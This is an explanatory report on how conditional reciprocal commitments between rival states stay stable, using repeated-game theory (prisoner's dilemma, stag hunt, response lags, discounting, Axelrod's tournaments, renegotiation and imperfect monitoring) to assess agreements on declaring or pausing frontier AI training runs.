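# When conditional reciprocal commitments hold: arms control, repeated games and agreements on AI

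## What is a conditional reciprocal commitment, and what does it mean for one to be stable?

A conditional reciprocal commitment is a promise of restraint that each side keeps only as long as the other keeps its own. Suppose the United States and China each promise to declare every large AI training run (the computation that produces a new model) before it starts. Each keeps declaring its runs as long as the other does, and no court can punish the one that stops.

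Rival states have restrained themselves on these terms before, over nuclear tests and strategic missiles, and several writers now apply the idea to frontier AI, the most capable current AI models. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through a demanding version of the declaration case. The two states ban any training run above a set amount of computation unless the side running it has declared it and opened it to monitoring. Neither state has to slow down, and each gives up only the chance to surprise the other, so Daley calls an agreement to give warning a weaker bargain than a cap on what the models can do.

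### A promise with a condition

The condition gives each side a reason to hold back. If a government unconditionally renounces a weapon, its rivals gain nothing by holding back in return, since they benefit from its restraint either way. A government that makes a one-sided gesture, such as stopping tests for a year and inviting rivals to follow, hopes they will respond but sets no terms. A commercial contract sets terms that a court can enforce, so neither party has to rely on its own power to retaliate.

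Gestures can turn into conditional commitments. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay later reprinted in a journal (Schelling, 2005), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a proposal that one side makes simply by acting, or by abstaining, and that continues "only for so long as" the other side matches it. His example was the United States and the Soviet Union, which at the time had refrained from testing nuclear weapons for some time, with no signed agreement and no right to inspect each other. He thought this was partly because each would probably resume testing if the other did.

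Schelling called this expectation the main sanction behind any arms-control agreement, including a signed one. If he was right, treaties and tacit understandings differ less than they seem to. A treaty between great powers has a ratified text and usually some inspectors, but what a violator fears is the other side's response. So a treaty without an outside enforcer can itself be a conditional reciprocal commitment. Schelling doubted that a written document would add much to the tacit restraint on using nuclear weapons in a limited war.

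These ideas come from theory developed around 1960. The most widely used definition of arms control is from Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They called arms control an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy". They wrote that it rests on recognizing that potential enemies, even though they are in conflict, share strong interests in avoiding a war neither side wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of war if it occurs.

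That definition doesn't require a treaty, fewer weapons or trust. Schelling thought trust was irrelevant, and suspected that two enemies would struggle to reach a real understanding unless both could admit how thoroughly they distrusted each other. Robert Bowie's narrower definition, from the same years, covered agreements among powers to regulate some part of their military capability, so it poorly fits a moratorium that nobody negotiated. The broader definition is more useful for conditional commitments because many of them are never written down.

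### Why cheating wins a single play

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe what each side stands to gain. Let *c* be a side's monthly payoff when both cooperate by restraining themselves, and *p* its payoff when both race. Let *t* be its payoff when it cheats and the other side does not respond, and *s* its payoff when the other side cheats it. Take *t* = 5, *c* = 3, *p* = 1 and *s* = 0. In each cell below, the first number is side A's payoff and the second is side B's.

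| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing gives A more in both cases, so A races without needing to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could each have had 3, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

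An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no side can gain by changing its own choice alone, though it need not be good for anyone. Both sides racing is an equilibrium. Mutual restraint is not one, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing instead.

The numbers in the table are arbitrary, and in a single play only their order matters. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates the payoffs for a pause between two AI powers from their components and gets the same order. In the example, a country values survival with full strategic control at 5 and survival with half the control at 3. Racing subtracts 0.8 from its payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that races while its rival pauses gets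 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. If both race, each gets 1.0. Gan concedes that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence.

### When restraint is the best reply to restraint

Now lower *t* from 5 to 2 and leave the other payoffs alone.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A still does best by racing, but if B restrains, A does best by restraining too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both race, and both sides prefer the first. Game theorists call this game the trust dilemma or the stag hunt, after a parable in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

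A small change in one assumption can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Gan's example, this happens if the chance that a lone racer causes a catastrophe rises from 20 to 35 percent and nothing else changes. Racing alone is then worth 0.65 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.45, just under the 2.5 that mutual restraint brings. So governments that disagree about which game they are playing may really disagree about how dangerous the technology is to the country that wins.

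Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a stag hunt. A state that pulls ahead still risks war with its rival, loss of control over its own system and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

How much confidence each side needs in the other depends on the game. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B's restraint. In the stag hunt above, A expects 3*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so restraint is the better bet once *q* exceeds one half. Katzke and Futerman use a wider spread of payoffs, with 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint that the other side exploits. (Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the side that restrains alone, but their argument works only if the 2 and the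 0 are swapped.) With those payoffs, restraint is the better bet once *q* exceeds one ninth, and they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. In a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better bet at any *q*, since even a side certain of the other's restraint would get 5 from racing and 3 from restraint.

### Keeping a promise without an enforcer

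But two governments that declare their training runs choose again with every run, and each can see what the other did last time. A repeated game models this situation, in which the same parties keep choosing and each can respond to the other's earlier choices. Repetition gives each side a reason to keep a conditional promise even when each round has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A side that breaks its promise to get 5 this month may get only 1 in each later month, when it could have had 3.

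An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, given how the others will respond, even without an outside enforcer. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser 1980), each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the present value of its expected gains from continuing.

This also shows a practical difference between the two games. In the stag hunt, each side needs to know enough about the other to be confident that it will cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side also needs to be able to retaliate in time.

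### What "stable" can mean

People who argue over whether an agreement would be stable often mean different things by "stable". In game theory, it usually means that neither side gains by cheating while the other complies. A self-enforcing agreement is stable in this sense, and anyone who knows the payoffs can check on paper whether an agreement meets this test.

An agreement that passes that test can still break by accident, so a second meaning of stability is that the agreement survives mistakes and shocks. Governments act on evidence that can mislead them. In the early 1960s, as Daley recalls, seismology could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. A false alarm, a signal of cheating when nobody has cheated, can set off the retaliation that each side had reserved for real cheating. New technology also brings shocks. Schelling noted that between two conferences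 on a test ban, somebody had discovered facts or ideas that made the ban look harder to police than it had a year earlier, and he thought negotiators should expect this every time.

The stability of a commitment depends a good deal on how the parties draw the limit. Schelling expected a moratorium on all nuclear tests to outlast a selective one in which each side picked its own permitted yields and altitudes. Ambiguous behaviour would gradually undermine the selective version, because neither side could be sure what the other thought it had promised.

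Stability can also mean that both sides want to enter the agreement and stay in it. Daley thinks the declaration agreement is plausible if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefit of concealment. The agreement fails without the second condition, because a state that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to give warning, even if its rival wants it. Good monitoring does not solve this, because the leader objects to the agreement itself.

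Gan also treats entry as a separate requirement. In the example above, each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 less 1.0), so neither will accept monitoring that costs more than that. Even where both requirements hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium of Gan's game, so the mathematics shows that cooperation is possible, not that two governments will reach it. Monitoring can also carry non-financial risks. Under Donald Brennan's definition, one of those that Arms Control Wonk revives, arms control should reduce the hazards of existing policies by more than the risk that the control measures introduce.

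Arms-control writers also use "stability" in a sense that is easy to confuse with these. When Henry Kissinger wrote around 1960 that arms control must above all increase stability, he meant an equilibrium between retaliatory forces that leaves an attacker unsure of success. This kind of stability is a property of the military balance, and an agreement that improves the balance may still be fragile.

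### From violation to response

Whether a threat to retaliate deters cheating depends heavily on timing. The detection delay, *D*, is the time from the start of a violation until the other side knows of it. The reversal time, ℓ, is the time the compliant side then needs to resume what it had given up. Their sum is the response lag, *L* = *D* + ℓ, during which the cheater benefits without facing retaliation.

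A breakout is a violation meant to gain a decisive advantage, rather than a temporary one, before the other side can respond. An advantage is decisive if the rival's later response can't undo it. The breakout time, *B*, is how long the violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. In the invented example below, one side breaks its promise and trains a large model in secret.

| Month | What happens | Quantity |
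|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secret training run starts | |
| 3 | The rival learns of it | *D* = 3 |
| 4 | The rival has resumed what it gave up | ℓ = 1, so *L* = 4 |
| 10 | The violator would reach a decisive lead | *B* = 10 |

With the payoffs in the first table, the violator gets 5 a month instead of 3 for four months, a gain of 8. After that it gets 1 a month instead of 3, so four months of racing wipe out the gain if it counts later months as heavily as earlier ones.

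If *B* is only three months, that reasoning fails. The rival still finds out and responds, but by then it has already lost the race, so the violator never suffers the consequence that was supposed to deter it. Daley makes the same point about monitoring. If a regime detects a banned training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, the other parties learn of it too late to prevent it.

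*B* is much harder to determine than *D* or ℓ because it depends on what advantage a lead gives. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower that starts six months behind and cheats from the first day of a pause catches up with the halted leader after 12 months. If catching up is decisive, *B* is 12 months. If the leader keeps waiting until a 36-month pause ends, the follower overtakes it before then. But after restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only that milestone counts, the follower's cheating never becomes a breakout.

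### The claim in dispute

The declaration agreement does well on reversal time, because a government that stops declaring its training runs has nothing to rebuild, so ℓ is close to zero. A halt is more demanding. It is an agreement to stop a whole line of development, such as the training of more capable AI models, and is called a pause when it has a planned end. A country that has honoured a halt may have to reassemble its research teams and its compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models) before it can respond to a violation, and the gain from cheating may be far larger.

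This suggests that agreements can last when the parties can respond quickly to cheating and cheating brings no decisive advantage, but that halts on advanced development fail to meet one or both of these conditions.

The second half of the claim is contested. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of Situational Awareness, that if the race is tight, any arms-control equilibrium in the early phase around superintelligence "seems extremely unstable". Katzke and Futerman think restraint on superintelligence can hold, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a verified halt that the United States and China would lead. Gan's model gives an intermediate result, a pause that both countries can support for a limited time.

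## When does the threat to stop cooperating keep a rival honest?

In the earlier example of a secret training run, the violator gained 8 over four months and lost it over the next four. The gain and loss cancel out only if a government gives later months the same weight as earlier ones, and few governments do. A leader may have left office by the time the rival responds, or the rivalry may have ended. The more a government discounts the future, the less a delayed punishment deters it.

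### How much the future has to count

Suppose two sides play a repeated game in separate rounds, and both follow the harshest rule available, permanent reversion. Under this rule, which game theorists also call the grim trigger, each side restrains itself until the other races once, and then it races forever.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight a side gives to a payoff one round away compared with the same payoff now. A side with δ = 0.9 values a payoff of 10 in the next round the same as 9 now. The discount reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If a government discounts the next round's payoffs by 5 percent out of impatience and sees a 10 percent chance that the relationship ends first, its δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

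A side that keeps its promise gets *c* in every round, which is worth *c*/(1 − δ) in total. A side that cheats gets *t* once and *p* in every later round, which is worth *t* + δ*p*/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when *c* ≥ (1 − δ)*t* + δ*p*, and this rearranges to

δ ≥ (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *p*).

The top of the fraction is the temptation, the extra payoff from one round of cheating. The bottom is the temptation plus what the cheater loses in each later round. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is 2/4, so cooperation holds if δ is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, keeping the promise and breaking it are both worth 6.

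### From rounds to months

In practice, a violator can start on any day, not just at the beginning of a round, and its rival responds after the lag *L*. The continuous-time version below was derived for this report from the same assumptions and is not a published result.

Let the payoffs now accrue per year. Let ρ be the annual discount rate plus the chance per year that the relationship ends. A payoff *x* years away is then worth e^(−ρ*x*) times the same payoff today.

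1. A side that keeps its promise forever gets *c*/ρ.
2. A cheater gets *t* until the response arrives after the lag *L*, which is worth *t*(1 − e^(−ρ*L*))/ρ. From then on it gets *p*, which is worth *p*e^(−ρ*L*)/ρ.
3. Keeping the promise is at least as good when *t* − *c* ≤ (*t* − *p*)e^(−ρ*L*).
4. Taking logarithms gives the longest lag the agreement can tolerate:

*L* ≤ (1/ρ) ln[(*t* − *p*)/(*t* − *c*)].

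This is the condition for separate rounds with e^(−ρ*L*) in place of δ, so a round in the simple model corresponds to one response lag. With the standard payoffs, the logarithm is ln 2, so the longest tolerable lag is about 69 percent of the horizon 1/ρ.

| ρ per year | Horizon (1/ρ) | Longest tolerable response lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | about 6.9 years |
| 1 | 1 year | about 8.3 months |
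| 2 | 6 months | about 4.2 months |

(ρ can exceed 1 because it is a rate. If a relationship ends at a rate of 2 per year, it lasts six months on average.)

Inspections that take years to find a violation can be enough for two rivals who expect to face each other for another decade, but not for rivals who think the next year will settle the contest. In the training-run example, the four-month lag is barely short enough at ρ = 2.

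### What negotiators can change

Detection delay and reversal time add together in *L*, so shortening either by a month has the same effect. The payoffs also matter, and the next table changes them one at a time while holding ρ at 1.

| Change | Longest tolerable response lag |
|---|---|
| None (*t* = 5, *c* = 3, *p* = 1) | 8.3 months |
| Cheating pays 4 instead of 5 | 13.2 months |
| Cheating pays 9 instead of 5 | 3.5 months |
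| Cooperation pays 4 instead of 3 | 16.6 months |
| Mutual racing pays 0 instead of 1 | 11.0 months |

If negotiators can bring *t* down to *c*, the limit disappears and the game becomes a stag hunt. As *t* rises, the limit never quite reaches zero, but it becomes too short to be useful. If the payoff from cheating is 50, the rival has about 15 days to respond.

The payoff *s* doesn't appear in the formula, so under permanent reversion, how badly a violation hurts its victim doesn't affect whether the other government will cheat. It does affect whether a government will sign.

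Lengthening the expected future is harder, because it means convincing both sides that they will still need each other's restraint in several years. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) counted the payoffs and "the shadow of the future" (the weight of later dealings on today's choice) among the conditions that let states cooperate with no authority above them. Oye also suggested strategies governments could use to alter the payoffs and lengthen the shadow.

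The formula assumes that the rival detects every violation after the delay *D*, never raises a false alarm, and stops the violator's gains by responding. It doesn't apply to a breakout, because the violator's gains last even after the rival responds.

### Cutting a concession into small steps

Schelling gave the example of two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too. Once one has paid, the other is tempted to keep its money. Each foresees this, so neither pays. If they split the million into many small contributions and take turns, each can test the other's good faith without ever risking more than one small contribution.

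Suppose two states each close ten weapons sites, one at a time, and can cheat only on the site whose turn it is. The temptation falls from 2 to 0.2, so a violator gets 3.2 until the rival responds. If that response still ends the whole agreement, the response-lag formula gives a longest tolerable lag at ρ = 1 of about 29 months, up from 8.3.

A threat to scrap ten closures over one site may not be credible, however. Schelling noticed the same problem with foreign aid. If a donor threatens to cut off all aid over a small misuse of funds, the recipient may ignore the threat because carrying it out would be so painful for both sides. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easy to believe. A government that can retaliate only on a large scale also allows its rival to cheat in steps too small to trigger the response.

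So the response should come in small sizes too, but this loses some of the benefit of small steps. If a violation worth a tenth of the whole brings a punishment worth a tenth of the whole, both the temptation and the later loss shrink to 0.2, and the longest tolerable lag returns to 8.3 months. Small steps still have the advantage Schelling stressed, which is that neither side risks much before it learns how the other behaves. To gain more than that, a government has to respond to small violations somewhat more than proportionately, and its rival has to believe that it will.

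The last of the ten closures has a problem of its own. When it comes, no further closure depends on it.

### Why a known last round is a problem

Suppose both sides know there will be exactly ten rounds. Neither can retaliate after round ten, so both race in that round. Both can foresee this, so restraint in round nine gains them nothing in round ten, and they race in round nine too. The same reasoning carries back to round one. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) gives this result for any number of players: if the number of rounds is finite, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect (race, in the terms used here) in every round. A textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games*, calls this the "perverse unimportance of repetition", and it is also known as the chainstore paradox.

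This reasoning fails at its first step if no round is certain to be the last. If the sides are otherwise perfectly patient, δ is the chance of another round, and with the standard payoffs a chance of one half is enough to sustain cooperation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) treats this uncertainty as the foundation of cooperation among egoists, arguing that players who do not know when the game will end have both an incentive and an opportunity to build cooperation on reciprocity.

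Strictly applied, the theory implies that an agreement unravels immediately if both sides know it will end for good in fifty years, while one with only an even chance of surviving each round can hold. Governments are unlikely to reason backwards over fifty years, but the argument has force near an expiry date that neither side expects to extend. It is also a reason to prefer agreements that continue until somebody withdraws over agreements with a fixed term and no successor.

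### How to respond to a violation

Permanent reversion is the strongest deterrent in this family of rules, but hardly any government would want to adopt it, because a single misunderstanding would end cooperation for good. Milder rules let cooperation resume after a mistake, but they deter cheating only if governments are more patient. The thresholds below come from the same kind of calculation as before, using the standard payoffs.

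| Rule | Response to a violation | Lowest δ at which cheating doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent reversion | Race forever | 0.50 |
| Three-round punishment | Both race for three rounds, then restrain again | 0.54 |
| Two-round punishment | Both race for two rounds, then restrain again | 0.62 |
| Tit for tat | Copy the other side's last move | 0.67 |
| Generous tit for tat | As tit for tat, but ignore one violation in ten | 0.74 |

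A single round of mutual racing isn't enough at any δ below 1, since the cheater gains 2 now and loses only 2 later.

Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then does whatever the other side did in the previous round. To end the punishment, a cheater must restrain itself for one round while the victim races, which lowers its payoff by 3. The rule is easy to explain and hard to misread, but mistakes echo. If one of two tit-for-tat players races by mistake, the other copies it in the next round, and they take turns exploiting each other indefinitely, each averaging 2.5 a round instead of 3.

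Generous versions stop the echo by letting some violations pass, but letting too many pass makes cheating worthwhile. If the victim ignores a violation with probability *g*, the cheater expects to lose 3(1 − *g*) in the next round. To deter cheating, this loss must be at least as large as the gain of 2. For a perfectly patient player, the two are equal at *g* = 1/3. At any higher *g*, the cheater comes out ahead however long the game lasts.

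### Axelrod's tournaments

Much of tit for tat's fame comes from two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. For the first, he invited specialists on the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs, and fourteen entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*). The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the highest total won.

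Tit for tat, the simplest entry, came first. It averaged 504 points a match. The runner-up averaged 500, and two players who always cooperate would each score 600. Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in any match, because it defects only after its opponent has. It won by doing well in nearly every pairing, while programs that tried to exploit their opponents lowered each other's scores.

All the entrants knew that a match would last 200 rounds, so by the strict theory their programs should have defected throughout, but most didn't. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is not the first to defect, and most of the pairings among them ended 600 to 600. The last-round problem still affected play by two of the eight, which beat tit for tat by 600 to 595, the score that results if a program cooperates for 198 rounds and defects in the last two.

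Axelrod circulated the results and ran a second tournament, which drew 63 programs. This time the players did not know how long a match would last. Under the rules, each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, a figure chosen to give a median match of 200 moves. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths beforehand and used them for every pair. Tit for tat won again. He attributed its success to the combination of being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear.

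That chance of ending corresponds to a δ of about 0.997, far above every threshold in the table of rules. The future therefore mattered a great deal in the tournaments, so they provide little evidence about whether cooperation survives when the game is likely to end soon.

Later work has also made tit for tat's victory look less general. Rapoport and colleagues reused the scores from the first tournament but split the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit for tat won 11 percent of the tournaments and the original runner-up won 30 percent. The eight "nice" programs, meaning those that did not defect first, together won 99.7 percent, so the results support being nice much more strongly than they support tit for tat.

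Tit for tat's original win also owed a lot to two weaker programs that happened to take part. Against one of them, Downing, it scored 597, while six of the other seven nice programs scored 309 or less.

How well tit for tat does also depends on the scoring rule. If programs are ranked by how many opponents they beat, it comes last, with no wins. In arms control, it therefore suits governments that care about how well they do in absolute terms better than those that mainly want to stay ahead of a rival.

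In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the replays. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, with extra rules for escaping mutual retaliation, won about 31 percent, so with different luck it might have won the original tournament and become the famous strategy. Entrants had seen tit for tat win the first tournament, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. The field was unusually cooperative, with players cooperating in 75 percent of moves.

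Knight and colleagues then gave each move a 1 percent chance of being flipped by accident. Cooperation fell to 65 percent, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. In a field of 272 strategies without these errors, Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries but came only 16th, behind many strategies trained by machine learning. When generous variants joined the original field, two of them finished first and third, and tit for tat finished fourth.

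For two governments, the reasons for the ranking matter more than the ranking itself. A government faces one or a few rivals it can talk to, not 62 anonymous programs. Retaliation still works better when the other side can see how to end it, and a rule still needs some forgiveness once mistakes are possible. How much forgiveness it needs depends on how often monitoring goes wrong.

### Cooperation is possible, and so is almost everything else

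Mutual racing remains an equilibrium here no matter how patient the two sides are, as in Gan's model of a pause. Meeting the condition on δ therefore doesn't mean they will cooperate.

The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If players in an endlessly repeated game are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any average payoffs that the game makes possible, as long as each player gets more than it could secure against the others' worst treatment. In the standard example each side can secure 1, so mutual restraint, which gives each side 3, qualifies. So does a lopsided agreement in which A always restrains itself and B races in one round out of four, which gives A an average of 2.25 and B 3.5. A gets less than it would under mutual restraint, but it would get only 1 if the agreement collapsed.

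Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, extended the point from payoffs to behaviour. Using the prisoner's dilemma as his main example, he showed that equilibrium theory puts virtually no restriction on what an observer might see over any finite stretch of an endlessly repeated game. A record of two states cooperating for ten years and then racing for five would therefore neither refute nor confirm the theory.

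Whether cooperation starts depends partly on how confident each side is that the other will reciprocate. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *q* that B will follow permanent reversion and otherwise expects B to race whatever A does. If A restrains itself in the first round and B turns out to be a racer, A gets 0 instead of 1 in that round but loses nothing later, because A then races too. If B is a conditional cooperator, A gains the benefits of cooperation in all later rounds. At δ = 0.9, restraint has the higher expected payoff once *q* exceeds about 6 percent. The threshold rises to 20 percent at δ = 0.75 and 50 percent at δ = 0.6.

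Repetition in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. The more future rounds matter to a government, the less confident it needs to be in its rival before it tries cooperating. Signals, history and small first steps can then affect whether the two sides cooperate, but the formula includes none of them.

### Would the victim carry out the threat?

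Under permanent reversion, a violation leaves both sides with 1 a round forever, when both could have 3. The cheater can then propose that they forget the violation and start again, and the victim would gain by accepting. But if the cheater expects the victim to accept, the threat won't deter it from cheating.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, built a theory around this weakness. They argued that a threat is implausible if carrying it out hurts the punisher and the players can renegotiate after a violation, and they showed that in many games this strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. (In 2019 Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in one of their proofs and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions.)

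According to a review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), the victim in the usual proof of the folk theorem punishes the cheat only because the cheat would otherwise punish the victim for failing to punish. It is hard to believe that real governments would behave this way.

Tit for tat has the same flaw. Suppose B races once by mistake and A knows that B will go on playing tit for tat. If A retaliates, the two take turns retaliating and average 2.5 each. If A lets the violation pass, both return to 3. A does better to let it pass when δ is above 0.67, which is also the minimum patience needed for tit for tat to deter racing. So players who are patient enough for tit for tat to deter them generally do better by not retaliating.

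The prisoner's dilemma does have a solution, which is to make the punishment benefit the punisher. After a violation, the cheater must restrain itself for one round while the victim races, so the victim gets 5 and the cheater gets 0. Both then return to restraint. The victim has no reason to waive this penance, since its payoff is higher than under cooperation. The cheater accepts because refusing brings only 1 now and the same penance later. With the standard payoffs, one round of penance deters cheating if δ is at least 0.67, and two rounds are enough at δ = 0.6.

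In an arms agreement, penance would mean that the violator pauses its arms buildup while the victim catches up. The violator has to accept this after it has already chosen to cheat once, and it will accept only if it still wants the agreement restored.

Compensation can also make punishment worthwhile for the player who carries it out. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, proved that some agreements survive renegotiation if the players can make transfers to each other and are rich and patient enough. In larger groups, the members can expel a violator. Expulsion may also hurt the remaining members, which casts doubt on the threat, but *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* finds that it can still promote cooperation, even when the number of rounds is finite. Theorists haven't settled how to model renegotiation, which *Explicit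 Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes as a longstanding challenge.

It is unclear how much renegotiation weakens deterrence in practice. A government that has just caught its rival cheating may be too angry, or too worried about its reputation with other states, to accept a fresh start. It may also no longer believe the rival's next promise. The pure theory leaves out these reactions, which make retaliation more likely.

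### Promises that carry themselves out

All these difficulties come from the delay between a violation and the response to it. A device that responded within the same round would remove them, and theorists have worked out what such devices could do.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the idea with a divorce. Two spouses play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each can be cooperative or aggressive. Each can hire a lawyer, and lawyers recognise each other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they settle amicably. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gains nothing, because the other's flexible lawyer turns aggressive at once. In the response-lag formula, *L* is zero, so the spouses can cooperate even if they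 are impatient and will never deal with each other again.

They prove that in any two-player game, a rich enough set of such devices allows voluntary conditional commitments to produce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The folk theorem allows the same range of outcomes for repeated games, but this result requires no repetition. The devices need careful design. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. The theorem avoids this circularity by making each device respond to the other device itself rather than to what that device ends up doing.

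Computer programs that can read each other's code come closest to such a device. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes the simplest version, in which a program cooperates if its counterpart's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This is brittle because the program defects even against one that behaves identically but has slightly different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton called this kind of commitment and transparency inaccessible to the systems of the time, and Kalai and colleagues warned that their own devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life.

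States mostly lack anything comparable. A government can't hand its decision to an agent that it can't dismiss and whose instructions its rival can read. Sometimes it can destroy in advance the option of breaking its promise. Schelling's example was two countries that may have to ruin an island to keep it out of military use. More often, the credibility of a government's promise depends on its rival's continuing ability to respond if the government breaks it.

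That ability can fade while the agreement is in force. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) point out that the usual repeated-game models leave out arms and knowledge that accumulate from one period to the next. In their model of a technology race, a leader might pay a laggard to stay out. But once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer race effectively, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader shares some of its discoveries instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. When the rewards for coming first are high, this bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

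## How good and how costly does monitoring have to be?

The calculations so far assumed that each side detects every violation and never accuses an innocent rival. In practice, an inspector can miss a hidden site, and an earthquake can look like a nuclear test. Missed violations make cheating more attractive, and false alarms make compliance less rewarding.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose both sides see the same monitoring result after each round, either an alarm or no alarm, and both race forever after any alarm. Let *a* be the chance of an alarm when both have complied, and *b* the chance when one has cheated. The derivation below is this report's own, not a published result.

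1. Let *v* be the average payoff per round that a side expects if both comply. It gets *c* now. The agreement then survives with probability 1 − *a* and collapses into racing with probability *a*, so *v* = (1 − δ)*c* + δ[(1 − *a*)*v* + *ap*].
2. Solving for *v* shows how much the agreement is worth compared with racing: *v* − *p* = (1 − δ)(*c* − *p*)/(1 − δ(1 − *a*)).
3. Cheating for one round gains *t* − *c* and raises the chance of collapse by *b* − *a*. Compliance is at least as good when δ(*b* − *a*)(*v* − *p*) ≥ (1 − δ)(*t* − *c*).
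4. Putting the second line into the third gives the condition for cooperation:

δ(*b* − *a*)(*c* − *p*) ≥ (*t* − *c*)(1 − δ(1 − *a*)).

With the standard payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, this reduces to *b* ≥ 2*a* + (1 − δ)/δ. The table uses δ = 0.9.

| Chance of a false alarm per round (*a*) | Lowest detection chance that deters cheating (*b*) | Average value of cooperation | Average wait for a false alarm |
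|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 3.00 | none occurs |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 20 rounds |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 2.05 | 10 rounds |
| 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.71 | 5 rounds |

At δ = 0.9, catching one violation in nine is enough if there are no false alarms, because a cheater stands to lose so much when it is caught. Each extra percentage point of false alarms requires two more points of detection, so no detection rate is high enough once the false-alarm rate *a* passes 0.44. Even a perfectly patient side needs the detection rate *b* to be at least twice *a*.

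Governments often respond to doubt by becoming more suspicious, which raises both the chance of detecting cheating (*b*) and the chance of a false alarm (*a*). Suppose an intelligence agency lowers its threshold for an accusation, so that *b* rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and *a* from 0.05 to 0.2. Either threshold deters cheating, but the lower one reduces the agreement's value from 2.38 to 1.71 a round, because a false alarm will probably end it much sooner.

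### Punishments that end

If the agreement works, nobody cheats, so every alarm is false. Both governments can work this out, but they still have to respond to alarms, because otherwise cheating would carry no risk. Permanent reversion would give up all the future benefits of cooperation over an alarm that is probably false.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in a cartel. Firms agree to hold back output to keep the price high, but they can't see each other's output. A low price may mean that a firm has overproduced or that demand has fallen. The firms can sustain the cartel by holding back output as long as the price stays above a threshold and, when it drops below, competing for several periods before returning to restraint.

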